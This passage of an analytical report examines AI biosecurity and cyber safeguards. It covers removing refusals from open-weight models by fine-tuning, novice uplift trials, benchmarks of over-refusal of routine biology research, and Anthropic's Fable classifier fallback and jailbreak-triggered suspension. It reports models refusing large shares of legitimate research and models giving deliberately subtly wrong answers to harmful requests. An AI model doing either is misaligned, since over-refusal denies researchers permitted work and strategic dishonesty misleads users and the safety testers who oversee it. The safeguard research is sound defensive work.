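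The reassuring comparisons of 2025 are of little use for judging the models that developers might release now. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes systems that are up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments, the kind of task on which gpt-oss fell short. Open-weight models have also become much better at hacking. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes tested one for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts, according to Forkast. OpenAI used a different simulation, so the results aren't directly comparable, but no model it tested in 2025 had succeeded unaided on even the easier networks in OpenAI's simulation.

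### Refusal mistaken for ignorance

The released gpt-oss scored 0.0 on the long-form questions about biological threats because it refused every one. The score therefore doesn't measure how much the model knew about the subject.

If a model answers a share *c* of the questions and gets a share *a* of its answers right, and refusals count as wrong, its score is

$$S = c \times a$$

When *c* is zero, *S* is zero whatever *a* is. Low scores above zero are also ambiguous. A model that answers one question in ten and gets 60% of those right scores 6%, and so does a model that answers every question and gets 6% right. Without refusals, the first would score about 60% and the second would still score 6%.

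For gpt-oss, the hidden value of *a* was high. With its refusals removed and the extra biology training added, the model beat the expert score of about 20%. Some of that gain came from the training and the web browser. However, OpenAI found that even the helpful-only versions could put together relevant information on all five stages of making a biological threat, from the initial idea to release. These versions could search the web during the test, so the result does not show how much of the information was in the weights, though that would matter little to an attacker.

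Refusals can also distort comparisons between models. Some of the rival open-weight models refused the same questions, and OpenAI had to get past those refusals before it could compare the models' knowledge. Its other biology tests use harmless questions that models rarely refuse. OpenAI separated refusals from other failures in its results, as the outside reviewers had asked. This matters most when a developer has both filtered its data and trained its model to refuse, because readers could otherwise mistake a low score caused entirely by refusals for evidence that the filtering worked.

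### Did halving the biology data do anything?

To test the effect of reducing gpt-oss's biology training data, OpenAI compared the model with o4-mini, which does about equally well on general tests of science and mathematics but did not have its biology data cut in the same way. If the cut had worked, gpt-oss should have been worse at biology. After removing the refusals from both models, OpenAI found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability predicted, and wrote that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

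In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, filtering kept out much of the dangerous biology that the models would otherwise have learned. The most likely reason for the difference is the amount of text removed. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every relevant document, while OpenAI kept about half of each dataset it reduced. If a fact appears in five documents and a developer discards half of all documents at random, the chance that all five disappear is (1/2)<sup>5</sup>, or about 3%. The model will usually still train on the fact, though less often, and may learn it less well.

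The weapons filters were meant to remove material completely, but the comparison may not have tested them. OpenAI does not say whether o4-mini's training text also went through GPT-4o's filters. If it did, the comparison measured only the effect of the halving.

Scale may also have contributed. The larger gpt-oss model has 17 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance* and trained on trillions of tokens, so it may have learned more from whatever the filters left in. This is plausible, but OpenAI didn't train an unfiltered gpt-oss, so its experiment can't confirm it.

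On the long-form questions in the model card, both gpt-oss and o4-mini could search the web, so either could look up and use information it had not learned. Web access could therefore have hidden a real loss of knowledge in a filtered model.

The biggest weakness of OpenAI's comparison is that it used two different models instead of two versions of one model, trained with and without the cut in biology data. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on text with an emphasis on science, which might have raised its biology scores and cancelled out the effect of the cut. GPQA, one of the tests OpenAI used to match the models on general ability, includes biology questions. If the cut had lowered gpt-oss's GPQA score, the model would have looked slightly weaker overall, and its biology results would have seemed normal for a model of that strength.

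So the result is fairly good evidence that halving some biology datasets restrains a model only weakly, but it is poor evidence about thorough filtering. Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, conclude that filtering can prevent a model from learning technical skills, but that its effectiveness may depend heavily on how the developer does it.

OpenAI also found the result somewhat reassuring, because if the missing biology text made so little difference, an attacker might gain little by training the model on it. But OpenAI did not try putting the filtered documents back, which the same study lists as something that might have made the model more capable. OpenAI's "worst case" may therefore be somewhat less dangerous than the real one.

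### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much ability refusals hide in models of different sizes. The researchers work at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. They estimate a model's "effective dangerous capability" by multiplying its accuracy on WMDP, *a*, by the share of dangerous requests it complies with, *c*. The safety gap is the difference that removing the safeguards makes:

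$$G = a_{\text{after}}\,c_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{before}}\,c_{\text{before}}$$

They measure accuracy by checking which of the four answer letters the model assigns the highest probability, even if it would otherwise refuse, so that refusals aren't mistaken for ignorance. They measure compliance separately, on 1,111 questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

The table gives the biology results for Meta's Llama 3 models, before and after the researchers removed the refusals by fine-tuning.

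| Parameters | WMDP biology accuracy, before / after | Compliance, before / after | Effective capability, before / after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57% / 57% | 2% / 58% | 0.01 / 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | 66% / 67% | 3% / 70% | 0.02 / 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 73% / 73% | 0% / 73% | 0.00 / 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion | 82% / 82% | 18% / 78% | 0.15 / 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 85% / 85% | 3% / 80% | 0.03 / 0.68 | 0.65 |

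Accuracy hardly changed at any size, so Meta's safety training had suppressed the models' answers without reducing their knowledge. The largest model looks almost as harmless as the smallest with refusals in place, but its effective capability is twice as high without them.

Greater knowledge accounts for only part of that doubling. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy rose by a factor of 1.5 and compliance after fine-tuning by a factor of 1.4. Fine-tuning also damaged the larger models less, lowering the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by only 5 in the largest.

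The gap shrinks at 70 billion parameters because that model already complied with 18% of the requests, so removing its refusals made less difference. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models show the same effect more strongly. The two smallest complied with about three-quarters of the biology requests before any fine-tuning and had almost no safety gap, while the two largest had a gap of about 0.6. Much of that increase came from the larger models' better refusals. A wide gap is a sign that tests of the released model are misleading, but the capability that remains once refusals are removed is a better measure of the risk from a determined attacker.

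Even that is a rough estimate. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be less accurate on dangerous questions than on WMDP's harmless ones, in which case the product overstates the danger. A model can also score well above 25% on WMDP's biology questions without knowing the subject, so the smallest Llama model's 57% overstates what it knows. The true difference between small and large models is probably wider than the table suggests.

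Companies can also remove refusals by accident. When the researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on conversations that contained only safe answers, its compliance with dangerous biology requests rose from 0% to 86%.

### Later open-weight releases

OpenAI's test has not become standard practice. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten of the most downloaded model families released between January and October 2025. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, but only gpt-oss came with results from tests of an altered model. Some other developers may have run such tests without publishing them. No leading open-weight release since then appears to have come with a comparable public study.

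Governments have tested some later models for a different purpose. UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before its developer, Moonshot AI, published the weights. They concentrated on cybersecurity. According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. Attackers would therefore have had few refusals to remove. That finding does not show how much more capable the model could become with further training, and an assessment of hacking ability does not indicate what it might do in biology.

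Some developers now accept that they should run such tests. Z.AI is the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, and its documentation for GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five kinds of safeguard that Casper and colleagues looked for. In November 2026, Z.AI published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. The framework requires worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning before a developer releases a frontier model's weights.

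## Two biology studies: whether refusals stop novices, and whether they fall on the dangerous requests

Tests like OpenAI's measure what a skilled attacker could get from a model after removing its refusals. Most people lack that skill and have to use a model as its developer offers it. How well refusals prevent misuse by these people depends on how much the refusals hinder a novice who wants dangerous help, and on whether the model refuses dangerous requests or ordinary research.

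### Novices with and without models

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet. The company Scale AI ran the study with SecureBio and published it that February. Participants did all the work on computers, not in a laboratory.

The 57 participants formed two groups. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, spent two months on written and multiple-choice questions. They alternated between tasks with models and tasks with only the internet, which largely cancelled out differences in ability. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python. Each usually did one long coding task, with or without models. People with models could switch between o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and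 several others, which were among the best available in mid-2025.

| Task set | Content | Tasks | Time limit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 60 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work with human pathogens | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Basic laboratory techniques | 40 | 1.5 hours |
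| LAB-Bench | Research skills, such as reading figures and handling DNA sequences | 28 | 1.5 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 18 | 4 hours |
| World Class Biology | Research questions in several parts | 20 | 6 hours |
| ABC-Bench | Coding, such as programming a laboratory robot | 3 | 5 hours |
| Long-Form Virology | A virology design problem in six parts | 1 | 13 hours |

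Zhang and colleagues' 4.16-fold gain in accuracy (margin of error 2.6 to 6.9) is a ratio of odds, where the odds of a correct answer are *p*/(1 − *p*) for an accuracy of *p*. Novices with only the internet had an accuracy of about 5%, so their odds were 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.22, or an accuracy of 18%. Accuracy itself therefore rose about three and a half times, which is still a large gain.

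Novices with models did better than the internet group on seven of the eight task sets. The exception was Long-Form Virology, where they scored 53% and the internet group scored 58%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models added little there because everyone had received the key scientific paper.

Novices using models outscored experts, who had the internet but no models, on three of the four task sets that allow a comparison. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, while experts scored 22.2%. Scale Labs writes in a summary of the study that years of study "can, in some cases, be approximated in hours with an LLM". However, the novices had an advantage because they were given up to 90 minutes per question, compared with 15 to 30 for the experts. The novices' scores with models were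 also mostly due to the models, since the best model alone usually scored higher than the novices using models.

### The 89.6% figure

According to the paper's abstract, 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" in getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. The body of the paper has a weaker version, that 89.6% of those with models gave "no indication of difficulty", which may include people who had trouble but didn't mention it.

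The appendix supports only the weaker version. After each task, participants wrote at least a paragraph of notes. The suggested topics included where they had got stuck and when a model had been unhelpful, misleading or frustrating, but not refusals or safeguards. Another language model then marked the notes that described a struggle with safety filters. It marked 10.4%, and the remaining 89.6% is the headline figure.

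The figure is still some evidence that refusals were not a serious obstacle, because a participant who was refused repeatedly would probably have mentioned it as a frustration. But it does not show how often the models refused. Scale AI's platform logged the participants' queries, so counting the refusals was probably possible and would have been much more informative.

It is also unclear what the 89.6% is a percentage of. The appendix's figures for people with models all fit a total of 77 (8 out of 77 is 10.4%), but only 57 people took part. The researchers may have counted a person once for each task set. The appendix also applies the label "LLM refusal" to 25% of the group with models and 22% of the group without. The second group had no model that could refuse them, so the label can't be a simple count of the refusals that participants met.

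Zhang and colleagues conclude that current safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use, but one of their results is some evidence against this. When they gave the Long-Form Virology task directly to four models, two refused most or all of it. This was also the only task set on which novices gained nothing from models. Refusals may have contributed to that, although participants could switch to a model that would answer.

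### The missing comparison

To find out whether safeguards reduced the novices' success, the trial would have needed a third group with helpful-only models. If *p* is the average accuracy of each group, the effect of the safeguards is

$$p_{\text{helpful-only}} - p_{\text{with safeguards}}$$

The trial measured a different quantity, *p*<sub>with safeguards</sub> − *p*<sub>internet</sub>, which was about 17% minus 5%. If novices with a helpful-only model would have scored 18%, the safeguards made almost no difference. But the trial is also compatible with a helpful-only score of 40%, in which case the safeguards prevented about two-thirds of the possible gain.

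The tasks also gave the safeguards little to act on. They were stand-ins for weapons work, and many were ordinary laboratory questions that developers want their models to answer. Explaining why a cell culture is dying, for example, is not a safeguard failure. Someone building a weapon would have to make more specific and suspicious requests, probably many times, and those might well trigger a safeguard that never triggered during the trial.

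The participants were also not typical novices in every respect. Some had experience of evaluating models and writing prompts, and according to the paper they included expert red teamers, people who test models by trying to make them misbehave. They were new to biology but knew how models react, so refusals may have hindered them less than they would hinder a beginner. On the other hand, Scale AI paid participants in the written tasks by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers, so a determined attacker might have tried harder than they did.

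### The same question in a laboratory

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues tested whether models help novices with physical work over 39 four-hour sessions. The organisers told participants what to achieve but not how, and left them to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks were using pipettes accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus that carries genes into cells, and measuring RNA. The main outcome was whether participants completed the middle three. Researchers registered the plan in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

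In each group, about one person in twenty completed all three tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the later tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models was ahead on 21 of them. From a statistical model that pooled the results, they estimated that access to language models made success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

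Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to complete the main sequence. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it could easily have missed a useful amount of help.

The models in this trial ran without safety classifiers, so classifiers cannot explain why the novices achieved so little, though the models' own refusal training may have stopped some requests. If novices gain little from a model without classifiers, then classifiers have little harm to prevent, at least for this kind of work and with models of that period. Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards on and found a large gain, but their participants did different work under different conditions, so comparing the two trials cannot show the effect of safeguards.

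People with some university training in biology may be a greater concern than novices. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that they could benefit more from AI models, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

Newer models could help novices more, but few good trials have tested them. Reflection AI ran a trial before releasing Beam in November 2026. Twenty novices planned the reconstruction of a virus with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, without knowing which, and the company checked the plans for 14 elements that would be necessary in a laboratory. It concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial as the company describes it does not support that conclusion, because it compared the models only with each other and not with using the internet alone. Reflection AI notes that the sample was small and that one result was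 an outlier.

### Misleading answers instead of refusals

Zhang and colleagues argue that a plausible but wrong answer often works better than a refusal. They say people recognise a refusal as a safeguard and look elsewhere, but a wrong answer may lead them to spend weeks confidently pursuing a dead end. Nobody has tested the idea in this setting. The paper presents it as an observation but gives no figures for it, and no group in the trial received deliberately misleading answers.

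The laboratory trial gives some reason to think this could work, because the models often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong by mistake. People with models first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but they requested the right ones at about the same rate. A novice who cannot recognise an error loses whatever time the model saved.

However, deliberate errors would be harder to hide from someone who compares answers from several developers' models, unless every developer adopted the same policy. In the appendix to Zhang and colleagues' paper, 83% of participants with access to models checked a model's output at some point, and about half expressed doubt about which of several models to believe.

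Some models already do this without being asked. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* describes models that answer harmful requests with text that sounds dangerous but is subtly wrong or useless in practice. The researchers found no apparent cause, and more capable models did it more skilfully. Such answers may waste an attacker's time, but they also make safety tests harder to interpret. A tester could mistake a useless answer for a dangerous one and conclude that the safeguards had failed, or mistake deliberate errors for a lack of knowledge.

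Legitimate users would suffer most. A scientist who gets a refusal knows to look for another source, but one who gets a convincing falsehood may waste months on it, publish it, or be hurt by it if the question was about handling something hazardous. Once biologists knew that a model sometimes gave deliberately false answers to users flagged as suspicious, they would also have reason to doubt its correct answers.

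The number of legitimate users a developer would mislead depends on how well its safeguards can tell them from attackers, and current safeguards do this badly. In one set of tests from July 2026, OpenAI's filters blocked GPT-5.5 from working on 40% of tasks taken from published research. Replacing those blocks with plausible errors would corrupt the same share of legitimate analyses, which is far too many for a deterrent that may not work.

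### Routine research and concealed hazards

The 40% figure comes from *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, from the companies American Wetware and LatchBio, wanted to know whether AI agents refuse the right biology tasks. An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps and can open files and run software.

Fourteen specialists wrote 107 tasks. The 61 routine tasks are based on published research, but many contain words that might trigger a filter, such as "pathogen". The other 46 are fictional requests that look like normal research but conceal a hazard, which an agent can find only by analysing the supplied data. One routine task is a request for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as a scientist developing an antivenom might make. One concealed-hazard task is a request for help producing an unnamed protein that is a toxin.

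Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 configurations, each combining a model from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI with a harness, the software that lets the model act as an agent. They ran each configuration three times on each of 107 tasks, for a total of 5,136 runs, of which 4,627 produced a result they could score.

Depending on the configuration, agents refused between 7% and 74% of routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of tasks with concealed hazards. Anthropic's Opus models had the highest refusal rates on both. Nearly every configuration refused routine tasks more often than those with concealed hazards.

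Not all of the routine tasks are harmless, and Wintermute and colleagues don't claim that an ideal agent would accept every one. A provider might reasonably be stricter with anonymous users than a scientific journal is with its authors. But a safeguard is hard to defend if it refuses published research more often than hidden attempts to make a toxin.

### Provider blocks and the model's own refusals

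Most of the refusals were blocks by the providers' filters, and the total refusal rate mixes these with the models' own refusals. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, gives a simple way to separate them. If the provider blocks a share *P* of requests, and the model refuses a share *D* of those that reach it, the total is

$$R = P + (1-P)D$$

Of the routine tasks given to GPT-5.5, the provider's filter blocked 40% and the model refused another 4%. Only 60% of the tasks reached the model, so *D* was 0.04/0.60, or about 7%. Changing the model's refusal training would do little to reduce refusals of legitimate research, because the filter blocked ten times as many tasks as the model refused.

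Wintermute and colleagues also asked the agents to judge whether each task was acceptable, instead of doing it, to test whether models can find the hidden hazards when they look for them. GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok models correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the concealed-hazard tasks, up from 13% when they were asked to do the work. A refusal counted as correct only if it identified a hazard that a human reviewer had listed.

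The researchers see promise in this, but call the result preliminary because the filters had blocked so many of the tasks. The gain came with a large increase in false alarms. In one configuration, GPT-5.5's own refusals rose to 20% of all routine tasks, or a third of the routine tasks that reached it. Asking a model to look for danger seems to have made it more likely to refuse tasks of any kind, and only slightly better at identifying the dangerous ones.

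### Are the filters reacting to words?

Configurations that refused more routine tasks also refused more concealed hazards, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rates (1 would be a perfect linear relationship). Wintermute and colleagues think this suggests that the surface wording of the request triggers both kinds of refusal. The routine tasks are full of alarming words, and the concealed-hazard tasks, though they avoid the most obvious ones, still contain technical phrases such as "DNA assembly" that a filter might react to.

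The correlation alone is weak evidence for this. If three systems refused 10%, 30% and 50% of routine tasks, and 50%, 70% and 90% of dangerous ones, the correlation would be a perfect 1, even though each system's refusal rate was 40 percentage points higher for dangerous tasks. The 16 configurations were also not independent, because half of them used Anthropic models, which probably had similar filters.

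The higher refusal rates on routine tasks are better evidence, because a system that recognised the hazards would refuse the concealed-hazard tasks more often, however strict it was overall. The gap between the two rates was also wider for organisms that require stricter laboratory precautions, at least over the three levels with enough tasks to compare, as we would expect if the names of dangerous organisms set off the filters.

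Wintermute and colleagues could not isolate the effect of wording because they did not reword any task. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) came closer by writing three versions of each of 47 protein-design tasks. The versions differ mainly in the target protein, which is a human protein in the benign version, a protein from a more dangerous organism in the borderline version, and a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled pathogens in the dual-use version.

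When Mahato ran these tasks on a Claude Opus model, the provider blocked the dual-use versions 55 percentage points more often than the benign ones. So the filter responds to risk that is explicit in the request. However, the task was the same in both versions, and designing a protein that binds to a toxin could be the start of an antidote. Together with the BioSecBench-Refusal results, this suggests that such filters detect dangerous subjects well but do poorly at identifying what the user intends to do with them.

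A raw refusal rate doesn't show this distinction. Weidener and colleagues instead subtract the share of benign requests a model refuses from the share of dual-use requests it refuses. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Of the 19 models they tested, Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.79, although it ranked seventh in overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions because it refused more benign requests without refusing more dual-use ones.

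### The cost of over-refusal

Over-refusal can be common even when questions are clearly legitimate. Mahato tested a set of such biology questions and found that the provider refused 33% of those sent to Claude Opus 4.8 and 32% of those sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of those sent to Gemini 3.5 or OpenAI's o4-mini were refused. Customers can't lower the Claude figures by adding their own filters or settings afterwards, because they never receive the answers.

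Agents make the problem worse because one refusal can stop a whole project. If a project takes ten steps and each has an independent 5% chance of a refusal, the chance of finishing without a refusal is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. Weidener and colleagues cite a test of protein-design agents in which three of six leading models refused every task.

These drawbacks might be acceptable if the refusals also stopped a catastrophe, which is the argument for broad restrictions such as the biology blocks on Anthropic's later model Claude Fable 5. But that argument is weak for refusals that mostly affect researchers and miss hazards someone has deliberately hidden.

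### Plain requests for dangerous help

BioSecBench-Refusal tests agents on tasks with deliberately hidden hazards, so an agent has to find the danger before it can refuse. It does not measure how often models refuse openly dangerous requests, and an agent that misses a disguised toxin may still refuse someone who asks for one by name. The benchmark also counts any attempt at a task as acceptance, even if the result would have been useless.

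SecureBio tested plain requests in the same month. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) put 542 questions to 52 models, ten times each. Models should refuse 398 of the questions if the user is an unknown member of the public. The other 144 are harmless biology questions, some of them about sensitive subjects. The researchers repeated the test on four of the models in July, a few weeks after the first run.

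| Model | Dangerous requests refused, first run | Dangerous requests refused, July | Harmless requests refused, first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | Not repeated | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | Not repeated | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95% | 95% | 11–14% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80% | 68% | 2–5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67% | 52% | About 2% or less |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 74% | About 2% or less |
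| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 6% | Not repeated | About 2% or less |

These results are much more favourable to refusals. The strictest models refused nearly all the dangerous requests and answered most of the harmless ones. The harmless questions they wrongly refused were mainly about subjects close to the dangerous ones, such as virology and biosafety. However, almost all the models handled one dangerous theme badly, and most answered every question about it. Marshall and colleagues do not name the theme.

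Of the 398 questions, 149 are about dual-use research, and Marshall and colleagues think verified scientists should be able to ask them. Refusing most of these is right when the public asks them, but it would obstruct the specialists who need the answers.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's improvement shows that better protection need not mean more over-refusal. Its refusals of dangerous requests rose by 28 percentage points, while the share of harmless requests it answered changed by no more than about two points. As this happened, Google's filters went from producing none of its refusals to producing almost all of them. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 became much more permissive over the same few weeks, so a refusal rate can be out of date by the time it is published.

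The effect of a refusal also depends on what other models will answer. DeepSeek-V3.1, which anyone can download, answered 379 of the 398 dangerous questions at least some of the time, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. Marshall and colleagues did not check whether the answers were accurate or detailed enough to be useful, and a permissive model may be less capable than a strict one.

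## Claude Fable 5: blocking subjects for the public and opening them to vetted users

If a provider's filters cannot tell a vaccine researcher from an attacker, the provider can block the whole subject for the public and open it to people whose identity and work it has checked. Anthropic did this on 9 June 2026, when it launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for approved organisations, which it described as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Their predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at hacking that Anthropic had released it in April only to a small group of companies that defend or run important software.

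The company can lift the blocks one subject at a time. It gave its cybersecurity partners Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity blocks, and it planned to give biomedical researchers a version without the biology and chemistry blocks but with the cybersecurity ones. Removable modules could offer the same choice by deleting knowledge, but Fable contains all the knowledge in Mythos, so its safety depends on the blocks working.

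### How a flagged request reaches a weaker model

Safety classifiers check each exchange with Fable in real time for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. If a classifier detects one of these, an older and weaker model answers instead, and the user gets a notice. At launch, this fallback model was always Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which describes the current version, cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8, but biology requests now go to Opus 5. Businesses that connect their own software to Fable have to set up the fallback themselves.

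A legitimate user loses less from a fallback to Opus than from a refusal, since Opus can answer most questions well. An attacker gets only the help Opus would give, and Opus may refuse too, as Opus 4.8 did with nearly all the dangerous requests in SecureBio's test.

In addition to using classifiers, Anthropic trains the model to decline dangerous requests. It also announced at launch that it would keep all Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days so it could find attacks spread over many innocent-looking requests.

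Before the launch, outside testers who were offered a reward spent over 1,000 hours trying to defeat the safeguards and found no universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks nobody can completely rule out universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them so slow and costly that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely.

### The safety margin

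Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless. Requests range from clearly harmless to clearly dangerous, with ambiguous ones in between, such as a request to find flaws in a program. A classifier makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between what it allows and what it blocks. If that boundary lay at the edge of the dangerous requests, the classifier would let some of them through. Anthropic moved the boundary well into the harmless requests, so a request allowed by mistake is usually harmless. The company calls the extra range of blocked requests the safety margin. The margin also protects against minor jailbreaks, which get a user only slightly past the boundary, but not against a universal jailbreak.

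A simple calculation shows why a wide margin and a good fallback go together. Let *p* be the probability that a request is part of an attack, *H* the extra harm if Fable answers it instead of the fallback model, and *C* what a legitimate user loses by getting the weaker answer. Blocking the request is worthwhile if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means

$$p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

With invented values of *C* = 1 and *H* = 9,999, the provider should block any request with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being part of an attack. If the provider refused outright, and this was four times as bad for the user, the threshold would rise to about 1 in 2,500. A provider with a better fallback can therefore justify blocking more harmless requests.

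Anthropic reported fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. These were concentrated among users such as biologists, who ask mostly about the blocked subjects, which most people never ask about. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes an immediate backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting.

The biology block was especially broad. Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but Anthropic was no longer confident that this was enough. It was worried about well-resourced groups doing risky research, and its models had become much better at practical science. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a harmless virus used in gene therapy. They outperformed specialised protein models without any training for the task. The same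 skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

Such broad restrictions also block work on medicines. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply.

Because Fable and Mythos are the same model, the gap between their scores roughly measures how much the blocks reduce performance on legitimate work. On a test of long programming tasks called Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. By November the gap had almost closed on a related test of scientific work, where Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Neither result is much of a guide to virology, where the blocks apply to nearly everything.

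### The June suspension

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to both models. It had learned of a report by Amazon researchers that Fable could still produce some behaviour it was supposed to block. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

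Anthropic defended itself with tests of several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which it found could do the same things. It concluded that the reported technique had reached only into the safety margin, where the blocked work was routine and defensive. If so, there was a fault in the safeguards but hardly any added risk.

The company trained a new classifier anyway, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests. The 99% figure covers only that technique, which the classifier had been trained to catch, so it can't be used to estimate how many other kinds of attack would fail. According to Anthropic, the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

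The government first approved Mythos 5, the version with fewer blocks, on 26 June for a set of American organisations it could identify. It lifted the controls on 30 June, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed in a post (Fortune, 2026). Fable returned the next day.

There was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was, which may be why a narrow one led to a worldwide suspension. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It rates a jailbreak on how much more it lets someone do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right.

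### Narrower blocks and verified users

Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules with advice from experts inside and outside the company. It then produced new training examples and retrained the classifier. The 7 August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Version 5.1 relaxed the cybersecurity blocks on 1 September.

| Request to Fable | At launch in June | After 7 August | From version 5.1 |
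|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a patient's laboratory results | Usually the fallback model | Usually Fable | Usually Fable |
| Virology, toxicology or molecular design | Fallback | Fallback | Fallback |
| Finding flaws in software | Fallback | Fallback | Fable, except in compiled programs |
| Writing code to exploit a flaw | Fallback | Fallback | Fallback |

If the August boundary is in the right place, about 85 of every 100 biology fallbacks at launch were unnecessary. Anthropic had expected many such fallbacks. It says building a precise classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months, so it launched with a crude one and refined it afterwards.

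But a company can always reduce false alarms by blocking less. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still "generally" flags harmful and dual-use requests, but its announcement gives no figure for how many it misses. It is also unclear what the 85% refers to. The August announcement applies it to all biology-related fallbacks, whereas Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applies it only to harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology, which is a smaller achievement.

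Programmers using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity classifier with version 5.1. Part of that drop came because Anthropic changed the rules to let the public use Fable to find software flaws, so the figure does not measure how much better the classifier had become at applying a fixed rule.

None of this helped professional biologists, whose requests still went to Opus. For them, Anthropic set up the Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. Approved scientists can use Mythos for research and development, with looser biology safeguards but all other safeguards still in place. A similar Cyber Verification Program serves security teams. Anthropic announced in August that the first life scientists had enrolled. Mythos 5.1 was still limited to American organisations in September. Anthropic had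 expanded both programmes by the time it released version 5.2 on 9 November, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in either field to apply.

So most biologists went without the strongest model for at least three months, and the loss was probably substantial. Mythos 5.1 designed proteins that bind to chosen targets, which is a first step towards many drugs. Nearly half its designs worked in the laboratory, compared with the usual 10–15%.

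The fallback arrangement also gets harder to maintain as ordinary models improve. Opus 5.5 belongs to the cheaper family of models that Anthropic recommends for everyday work. With its safeguards off, it beat Mythos 5.1 on all three of these tests, within about ten weeks of that model's release:

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 without safeguards | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
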